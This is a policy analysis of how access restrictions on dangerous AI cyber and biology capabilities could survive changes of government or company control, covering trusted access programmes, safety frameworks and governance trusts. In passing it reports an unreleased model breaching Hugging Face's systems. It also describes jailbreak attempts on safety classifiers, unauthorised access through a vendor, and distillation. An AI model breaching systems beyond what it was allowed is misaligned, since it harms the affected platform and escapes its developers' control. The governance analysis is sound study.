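# Keeping restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities in force when governments or company owners change

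## What an access regime is and what can undo it

An access regime for artificial intelligence is the set of rules on who may use a dangerous capability and on what conditions, together with the bodies that apply those rules. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause mass harm if misused, mainly in cyberattacks or in biological and chemical weapons. The main examples of access regimes date from 2026, when the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began offering some abilities of their strongest models only to customers they had vetted. Such schemes are usually called trusted access programmes.

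These programmes depend on whoever runs the companies and, increasingly, on whoever runs the United States government, and both change. Political turnover means a change of government, or of the officials who apply a rule. Change of control means that power over a company passes to new hands, by sale, merger, share issue, insolvency or the loss of its founders. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. That duty does not forbid directors to sell the company or to open a restricted model to everyone.

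Proposals for making a regime outlast the people who set it up fall into five types: rules that a company writes into its charter or safety policy, a trust or nonprofit that chooses the company's board, a law enforced by an independent agency, a golden share (usually a single share that lets a government veto specified company decisions), and a treaty.

### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI moved first, announcing a pilot in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Applicants who proved their identity and described their professional need could use the company's best models for dual-use work, meaning work useful to both attackers and defenders.

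Two months later Anthropic withheld a whole model. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that in tests the model reproduced a vulnerability and wrote a proof-of-concept exploit on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. Under the terms in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic let eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. It gave the same access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June the company extended the offer to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100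 million people.

Later that month Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5. The two differed in their classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. Mythos 5 ran without the cyber classifiers. The barrier between the two products is strong but not absolute. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

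Anthropic's present arrangement dates from October, when it moved the Glasswing members into an enlarged scheme with three tiers, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI had reorganised its own scheme in August under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for everyday defence and a Red tier for offensive testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the tier matters, using an internal test of requests for things like exploit chains and ways around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red members, completed 95.0%.

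Developers also restrict access to biology capabilities. In April, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and related research, for vetted enterprise customers in the United States, and in September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists as conditions legitimate research with a clear public benefit, governance that can prevent misuse, and a secure environment limited to approved users. OpenAI also requires applicants to show that the research fits their institution's mission. A subscription does not include access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. In August, Anthropic's Fable models still blocked professional biology queries, and the company was setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government.

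| Programme | Who may apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
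| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Models trained for offensive security work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations | A model specialised in biology and chemistry |

By the end of November, verified security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2, the newest version, in a part of Amazon's cloud built for government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) also says that some of the organisations with early access to the restricted model reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. OpenAI's strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red membership, and OpenAI warns customers that no contract or purchase guarantees admission.

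In all these programmes the developer does the vetting. It checks identity papers, business registrations and professional credentials, and at the higher tiers it asks for things like background checks on staff and proof that someone with authority over a system has approved each test. The US government takes part only in vetting for Specialized Access, where it reviews every application with Anthropic. The developer also writes the terms. The rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* say the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The contract for Trusted Access for Cyber lets OpenAI take any action it thinks necessary for safety or for its business, including suspension without refund and new conditions. These clauses give the companies ample power over their customers, but nobody outside a company has a right under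 them to insist that it keep the restriction.

That concentration of power drew comment early. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and pointed out that selective access lets the companies earn money from models they consider too risky to sell openly. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, called Glasswing a promising start that left too much to the judgment of individual firms. At the launch, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body bringing together public and private organisations might eventually be the best home for the work, but in October it assigned the partners to a tier of its own programme.

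### Why control of the weights matters

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who holds a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable, the public product, therefore also has the dangerous capability, and the safeguards around the model keep the public from using it. A thief or buyer who obtained Fable's weights could use that capability without the safeguards.

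OpenAI trained some of its restrictions into the model itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses most advanced attack requests after the company switches off the outer filters. But OpenAI trained Sol further to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, and the completion rate rose from 2% to 95%. Someone else with the weights and enough skill could try the same.

Control of the weights also determines whether a mistake can be reversed. As long as customers reach a model through servers that the developer controls, the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default for this purpose. Nobody can monitor or recall a copy that runs on someone else's machines. A rule about who may log in is therefore of little use without a rule about who may hold, copy or sell the weights, which must also cover any cloud company that hosts the model.

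Even if a company keeps its weights safe, other companies can develop the same capability. When Mythos Preview appeared, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, told Axios that other companies would match it within six to 18 months. In June Anthropic estimated six to 12 months and warned that rivals might release such models without safeguards. OpenAI got there at the early end of that range or sooner. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because it had reached critical hacking ability in safety testing. OpenAI has since released Astra, with its standard safeguards on for ordinary users. The Just Security analysis concluded that restricting a release only buys time, and that safeguards work as a strategy only if they cover every model with the capability, including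 Chinese open-source models.

Each new generation of models brings capabilities that the last one lacked, so the question of who may use them keeps coming up. Although a durable institution may not be worth building for a single model, whose capabilities could spread before the next election, a body that decides these questions well has to last much longer than any one model's head start.

### How a regime ends

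The simplest way to end an access regime is to repeal it openly. A legislature strikes out a law, a state leaves a treaty, a board deletes a policy, or a company puts the restricted model on general sale. Open repeal is visible, so opponents know when to fight it. It can also be the right decision if the danger has gone. Anthropic, for example, has wanted from the start to offer Mythos-level capabilities widely once its safeguards are good enough. Repeal is a problem when the danger remains and only the people in charge have changed.

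Quiet amendment weakens a rule without repealing it. The company might raise the cap of 75 users, accept weaker proof of identity, or adjust a classifier so that it flags fewer requests. Some of these changes are ordinary maintenance. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that it had deliberately set the classifiers too strictly and hoped to narrow them as soon as it could, because they caught harmless requests. Without access to the test results, an outsider who saw the number of blocked requests fall could not tell whether the classifiers had become more accurate or more permissive. A company can also tighten its rules. From 15 December 2026, for example, even the lowest Anthropic tier requires login methods that resist phishing. The same people can tighten or loosen the rules without anyone else's agreement, which is what matters for durability.

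Capture means that the body applying the rule comes to serve the interests it should restrain. This can happen without bribery. Reviewers who hear every day from eager applicants, and never from the possible victims of an attack, will drift towards approval. The present programmes have this risk by design, because the firm that judges the applicant also sells to it. So far, commercial motives have not visibly overridden the rules. Applicants for the higher tiers face demanding checks, and both developers turn away paying customers. But the pressure to approve will be heavier under owners who bought the company for its revenue.

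An access regime can also fail for lack of staff, because people have to vet the applicants and demand grows faster than the number of reviewers. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but has been missing that target because so many arrive. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where each case also needs time from the US government. If a new administration or owner halved the number of reviewers, the written rule would stay the same, but either the queue would grow until legitimate defenders gave up, or the remaining reviewers would approve applications they had not read properly.

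Transfer takes the model, or the team able to rebuild it, to an entity that the rule does not cover. A sale of the company may do this, and so may a licence to a foreign affiliate or the hiring away of a research group. OpenAI forbids its approved customers to resell or share access, but that term binds the customers and says nothing about what OpenAI may do with the model itself. Some transfers happen against the developer's will. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts at distillation, and at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of the company's vendors, according to Just Security. (That group gained use of the model, which the company could still shut off. Stolen weights would be another matter.)

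In the last ending, repurposing, a rule or institution keeps its form but serves a different purpose. A government could use a list of approved users to reward friendly companies or to press an ally in a trade dispute, while every application still went through the proper channels. Early signs are ambiguous. The Trump administration reportedly opposed a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing, which may have been out of caution about hackers or to keep an advantage at home, and European governments complained that a private American firm was making decisions that affected their security. In June the US government suspended both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that the government then cleared Mythos for vetted defenders, while the more heavily safeguarded Fable stayed blocked.

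### Five questions for any design

A design that stops one of these endings may do nothing about the others. A law that only a legislature can repeal is safe from a new chief executive and can still lose its budget. Five questions bring out such gaps:

1. Who can change the rule, and whose agreement do they need?
2. Who can enforce it, and can they act if the company or the government would rather they did not?
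3. What event triggers it: a test result, a sale of shares, a date, or someone's judgment?
4. Does it bind a successor, such as a buyer, a new board or the next government?
5. How does anyone correct an error, whether the rule is too strict or too loose?

The trusted access programmes do badly on most of these. The developer can change the rules alone. It also enforces them, since the contracts give the company remedies against its customers but give outsiders none against the company. The developer's own testing is usually the trigger, under a safety framework (its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards). A buyer of the company would have the same discretion as the present managers. The programmes are good at correcting errors, though. A rejected applicant to Anthropic can try again after seven days, and the company can loosen or tighten a classifier without a parliament's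 approval. In six months Anthropic went from about 50 chosen organisations to a scheme open to individual researchers, and probably few statutes have adapted as fast.

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary decision of the same body. Entrenchment protects bad rules as well as good ones, which is the central difficulty in making an access regime last.

### An illustrative calculation

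A simple calculation illustrates what entrenchment can and cannot do, though the probabilities are invented and only the pattern matters. Suppose one office-holder can revoke the rule, three successions take place over the period of interest, and each newcomer has a 20% chance of wanting the rule gone. The rule survives each succession with probability 0.8, and all three with probability 0.8³, or about 51%.

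Revoking the rule might instead require the consent of two office-holders, such as a minister and the head of an independent agency, both replaced at each succession. If they decide independently, the chance that both want to revoke it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% at each succession, and the rule survives three successions with probability 0.96³, or 88%. If one election changes both minds together, requiring the second consent adds no protection, and the chance of survival is 51% again. Real cases will often lie in between. If a common cause decides for both half the time and they decide separately otherwise, the chance of revocation at each succession is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%.

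| Who must agree to revoke | Chance of revocation at each succession | Chance of surviving three |
|---|---|---|
| One office-holder | 20% | 51% |
| Two, independent of each other | 4% | 88% |
| Two, partly swayed by the same events | 12% | 68% |
| Two, both changed by one election | 20% | 51% |

Where the signatories come from therefore matters more than how many there are. Two officials appointed by the same president are close to the bottom row. A government and a foreign treaty partner, or a board and a court, may be nearer the second row, though a war or a financial crisis could sway both parties at once.

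Requiring a second consent makes it harder to remove a rule that has become useless. Suppose each office-holder, deciding independently, has an 80% chance of recognising that the rule is useless. One acting alone would remove it with probability 80%, while two who must agree would do so with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

The calculation also covers only open repeal. A newcomer who lacks the votes to revoke a rule may still be able to cut its staff, replace its reviewers or allow the model to be moved elsewhere, and may not need the second consent for any of these steps.

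A regime is less likely to last if it depends on more working parts, whereas adding consents has the opposite effect. For example, a regime might need a body to vet users, a monitoring system to catch misuse, and secure storage for the weights, and fail if any one of them fails. If each part independently has a 90% chance of holding over the whole period, the regime has a 73% chance (0.9³). Giving each part an independent backup that is also 90% reliable would raise each part's chance to 99% and the regime's to 97%, but somebody would have to keep paying for the backups through the same changes of government and ownership.

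## The case for rules that companies write for themselves

The simplest of the five designs leaves the rules with the developer. Its defenders point out that the developer runs the first tests on a new model, so it learns what the model can do before anyone else. It can act on the results within days, without a hearing or a vote, and can change a threshold when new evidence shows that it was too high or too low.

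OpenAI's response to two scares in the summer of 2026 illustrates the argument. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests had raised concern about the hacking ability of Astra, the model whose release it delayed in August. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that right after the breach it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. After deciding on 7 August that Astra's hacking ability might be critical, it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It also halted one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. An outside agency would have needed OpenAI's own test results to order any of this, and would probably have taken longer.

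Good practice may also spread from one company to the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Amodei is not a neutral source, but safety frameworks did spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and two years later *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve. Governments helped by holding a summit in Seoul in 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, some of which make a published framework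 enforceable.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework ties precautions to test results. The developer first defines a capability threshold, a description of something a model could do that would make severe harm much more likely. It then runs evaluations, which are tests designed to draw out the model's full ability, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model crosses it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before the next step, which may be release or further training. A senior person at the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

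OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. In September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

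At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff members recommends what to do, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons
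- the ability to stand in for the few experts who could develop new ones
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe
- automation of research, above all of AI research itself

Anthropic considers the last threshold met if, for example, automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress and the trend looks set to speed up further. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If developers normally gain a factor of 9 in a year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), they would have to gain a factor of 81 (9 × 9) instead.

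For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it commits unconditionally only to its own plan. For known biological weapons, that plan includes classifiers for ordinary users and exemptions for trusted ones, which together form the basis of a trusted access programme. None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, although that danger is the main reason for restricting Mythos. A future management could therefore open Mythos to everyone without changing any threshold in the policy.

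Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board, must also approve. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust, which has no veto.

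OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

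If OpenAI kept this promise, it would give up the usual excuse for cutting corners, that a rival will get there anyway. But OpenAI decides for itself how close a rival is and whether that rival is safety-conscious, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. A chief executive who did not want to stop could decide that no rival qualified.

### The amendment record since 2025

Anthropic has revised its policy at least seven times since the start of 2025, including five times between February and July 2026. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, added a second document in May 2026 and began another rewrite that August.

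| Revision | Added or redefined | Removed or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes; separate thresholds for two levels of AI research | Commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Categories for self-replication and hidden capabilities | Persuasion tests; ban on releasing models above medium risk |
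| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Duty to secure models against sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports; public safety goals | Commitment to pause whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that the company may always pause | Nothing of substance |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Nothing |
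| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Nothing clearly |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Public account of how OpenAI meets new legal duties | Nothing; the older framework stays |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Duty to disclose redactions | Full reports for all regular staff, now for at least 200 employees |

Several of these changes made the rules stricter, but the one that matters most for durability loosened them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two conditional ones. Anthropic will delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also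 delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, and its own are worse. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Fortune (2026), in June it supported a pause on condition that several leading developers in several countries stop on the same terms. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it made the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic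 Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

In exchange, Anthropic took on more public reporting. Its new safety goals are not hard commitments, but it grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that it met one goal almost three months early. That goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons classifiers that works at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined.

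The timing of the changes is evidence against the policy's durability. Version 2.2 dropped the requirement to guard against sophisticated insiders eight days before Anthropic first applied the security standard in question, to Claude Opus 4. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a research threshold. An innocent explanation is that a company learns whether a rule makes sense only when it has to apply it. Anthropic argued, for example, that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, which a jailbreak would allow more easily than a theft by an employee. Even so, outsiders cannot rely much on a rule that the company can loosen just before first applying it.

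On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the research threshold under the weaker version of its policy, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's newsroom or policy pages. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond by logging its AI development more fully, pursuing ambitious security research, testing how its models behave and producing externally reviewed reports. It need not stop unless one of the two conditions about competitors holds.

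Even the date of the crossing is uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". A week before 15 July, version 3.4 had ruled out one reading of the threshold that would have made it easier to cross.

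OpenAI too has made its rules depend on its rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that, after revising its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the company would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. It had previously promised to release nothing above medium risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI pointed instead to stronger requirements for judging whether a risk has been sufficiently reduced, which is compatible with Fortune's account. Although the Charter treated a safer rival's lead as a reason for OpenAI to stop, the revision made a less careful rival's release a possible reason to go ahead.

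The same revision ended OpenAI's tests of how persuasive its models are, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A year later, the law led OpenAI to address a related danger, harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how the company's practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older Preparedness Framework tracked biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI (2026), the older document remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Those extra practices are probably the easiest to drop, because a regulator may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only there.

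### How the frameworks score

The fullest comparison of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), predates Anthropic's rewrite. It scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

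The researchers also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. It would score 75% on risk governance, which covers matters such as who decides, who audits and what the board oversees. The median was 20%, and no other part of the assessment had so wide a gap. Most companies had therefore not adopted better governance rules that were already in use elsewhere in the industry. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

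Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that when a company publishes no log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Their scores rest partly on judgment and measure what companies put in writing, so a firm with good habits but a thin document would score badly. Written text is still the right focus for durability, because habits can disappear when the people who have them leave. Anthropic publishes a log of changes with reasons, which made the loss of its pause commitment easy to trace but did not prevent it.

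### Why developers want rules they can revise

Developers reply that a policy nobody could revise would be worse. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to test often rather than well. The policy also specified some test methods in advance, and these soon went out of date. In 2024 Anthropic doubled the interval to six months and dropped some of the fixed methods. The company had missed the old deadline by three days, and the new one was easier to meet, but few people would want a company to keep using a bad test just because it had promised to.

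OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the same point. After the Hugging Face breach, the company concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing 2025 framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. A ban on changing the framework would have blocked that rewrite. Companies might also promise very little if they expected their promises to be permanent.

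These are reasons why someone must be able to amend the rules, but they don't settle whether the company should be able to do it alone. A developer could, for instance, be free to tighten a rule immediately but need an outsider's consent to loosen it. It could also publish each change some months before it takes effect. Anthropic can currently publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so critics might not learn of a weaker rule until it already applies. Either reform would entrench the rules slightly, which could make mistaken ones harder to fix.

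### What a new chief executive or owner could change

A new chief executive of Anthropic could not rewrite the policy alone, because the board must approve any change. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also join in proposing changes, but this adds less protection than it seems to, because the officer is an employee and hardly independent of the chief executive. Management, not the policy, determines much of what keeps Mythos restricted, such as the access tiers and the classifier settings. With a compliant officer, a chief executive could also decide that a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead, as long as the argument for doing so does not rely on what competitors are doing.

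Future leaders could drop the present leadership's recent promises just as easily. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. Amodei described the wait as an experiment that he hopes to formalise later. Until he does, a successor could end it without changing any formal rule.

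At OpenAI the chief executive has more formal power, since the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations and its advice on amendments goes to the chief executive. The board would have to step in to stop a change.

An owner who controlled the board could go further at either company and repeal the whole framework. Anthropic's policy provides for anonymous reports by staff and a roughly annual outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures. But both cover only compliance with the policy in force, so following a weaker version would not count as a violation once the board had approved it.

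## The case for trusts and nonprofits that choose the board

A board can approve a weaker safety policy, so it matters a great deal who chooses the directors. In an ordinary company the shareholders choose them, and shareholders usually gain from a sale because buyers tend to offer more than the market price. The harm from a carelessly handled dangerous capability, however, would fall mostly on people who own no shares. A trust or nonprofit that chooses the board is meant to address this by giving the choice to people who would gain nothing from a sale.

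Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 shows roughly how much a founder could gain from a sale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company's co-founders held about 240 million ordinary shares each. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, given by Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, each holding was worth about $21.3 billion. A buyer who paid 30% above that price would add $6.4 billion to the value of each holding. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of the equity, but would still gain about $1.3 billion on the remaining fifth, while a trustee without shares would gain nothing.

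Another argument for these bodies is continuity. Someone who buys most of the votes in an ordinary company can replace its directors, but buying shares does not give them the power to replace trustees who choose their own successors. Trustees and the directors they appoint can also respond to situations that nobody foresaw. A charter clause against selling the company might not cover licensing its best model, but a director who worries about misuse can vote against either.

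People without a financial stake also lose no money if they damage the company. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, object that Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions from investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, added in an interview that such guardians may bring about the opposite of what they want. He also argued that anyone judging the arrangement should imagine less congenial successors, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. That is the right test for an access regime, and the result depends on who picks the trustees and who can remove them.

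### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its trust in 2023 and created a class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone. The stock pays nothing and carries no vote on general matters, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered its shares for sale, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In September 2026 the company merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one.

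Accounts of how many directors the trust elects differ because the number has changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, later two, and eventually three. The board now has seven seats. According to the registration statement, the trust elects a majority of them, and Zinner, citing the final prospectus, counts four. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats.

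A trust that can elect most of a board can lose its majority if it leaves a seat empty. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees made up most of its board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of them resigned in May and that the seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so for at least four months he and the other two shareholder-elected directors could have outvoted the trust's three appointees. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

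The sitting trustees fill each seat by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. There are five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. With four trustees in office, three votes are enough to fill a seat. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit.

The four trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters for access rules because a trustee has to judge whether a director understands what a model like Mythos can do.

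*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But a ban on owning shares does not stop a trustee from hoping for a paid job at the company, and a waiting period of a few years between the two roles would be easy to add.

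Trustees have little direct power over products. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot order the company to keep Mythos restricted. They can elect directors who would insist on the restriction, remove directors who would not, give advice, and use the few rights that Anthropic's safety policy gives them.

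The charter before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including, according to loops, transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Advance notice gives the trust time to act through its directors, though it does not give the trust a veto. Corporate rules rarely give the transfer of a model the same weight as the sale of the company, as this one did.

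### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment and built in a way to undo it. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajorities rose as the trust gained more directors. Shortly before the listing, loops examined the charter and found that it contained no such override. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock needed the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published. On 22 October, with the share sale weeks away, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

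Fried considers the override a strength because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will back off before a conflict becomes serious. They can influence the company's direction, but only within limits. He prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's for this reason. For someone who wants restrictions to last, the threat of dismissal is a weakness, because the trustees are most likely to back off when a restriction costs investors the most. The disagreement depends on whether one worries more about trustees ruining a sound company or about investors removing a sound restriction.

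The listing changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can do so together. Employees have their own share class for votes on certain limited matters. Outside investors cannot reach a majority of the general vote by themselves, so hedge funds that wanted to remove the trust would need the founders' help. The trust is therefore safer from stock market investors than it was from its private investors.

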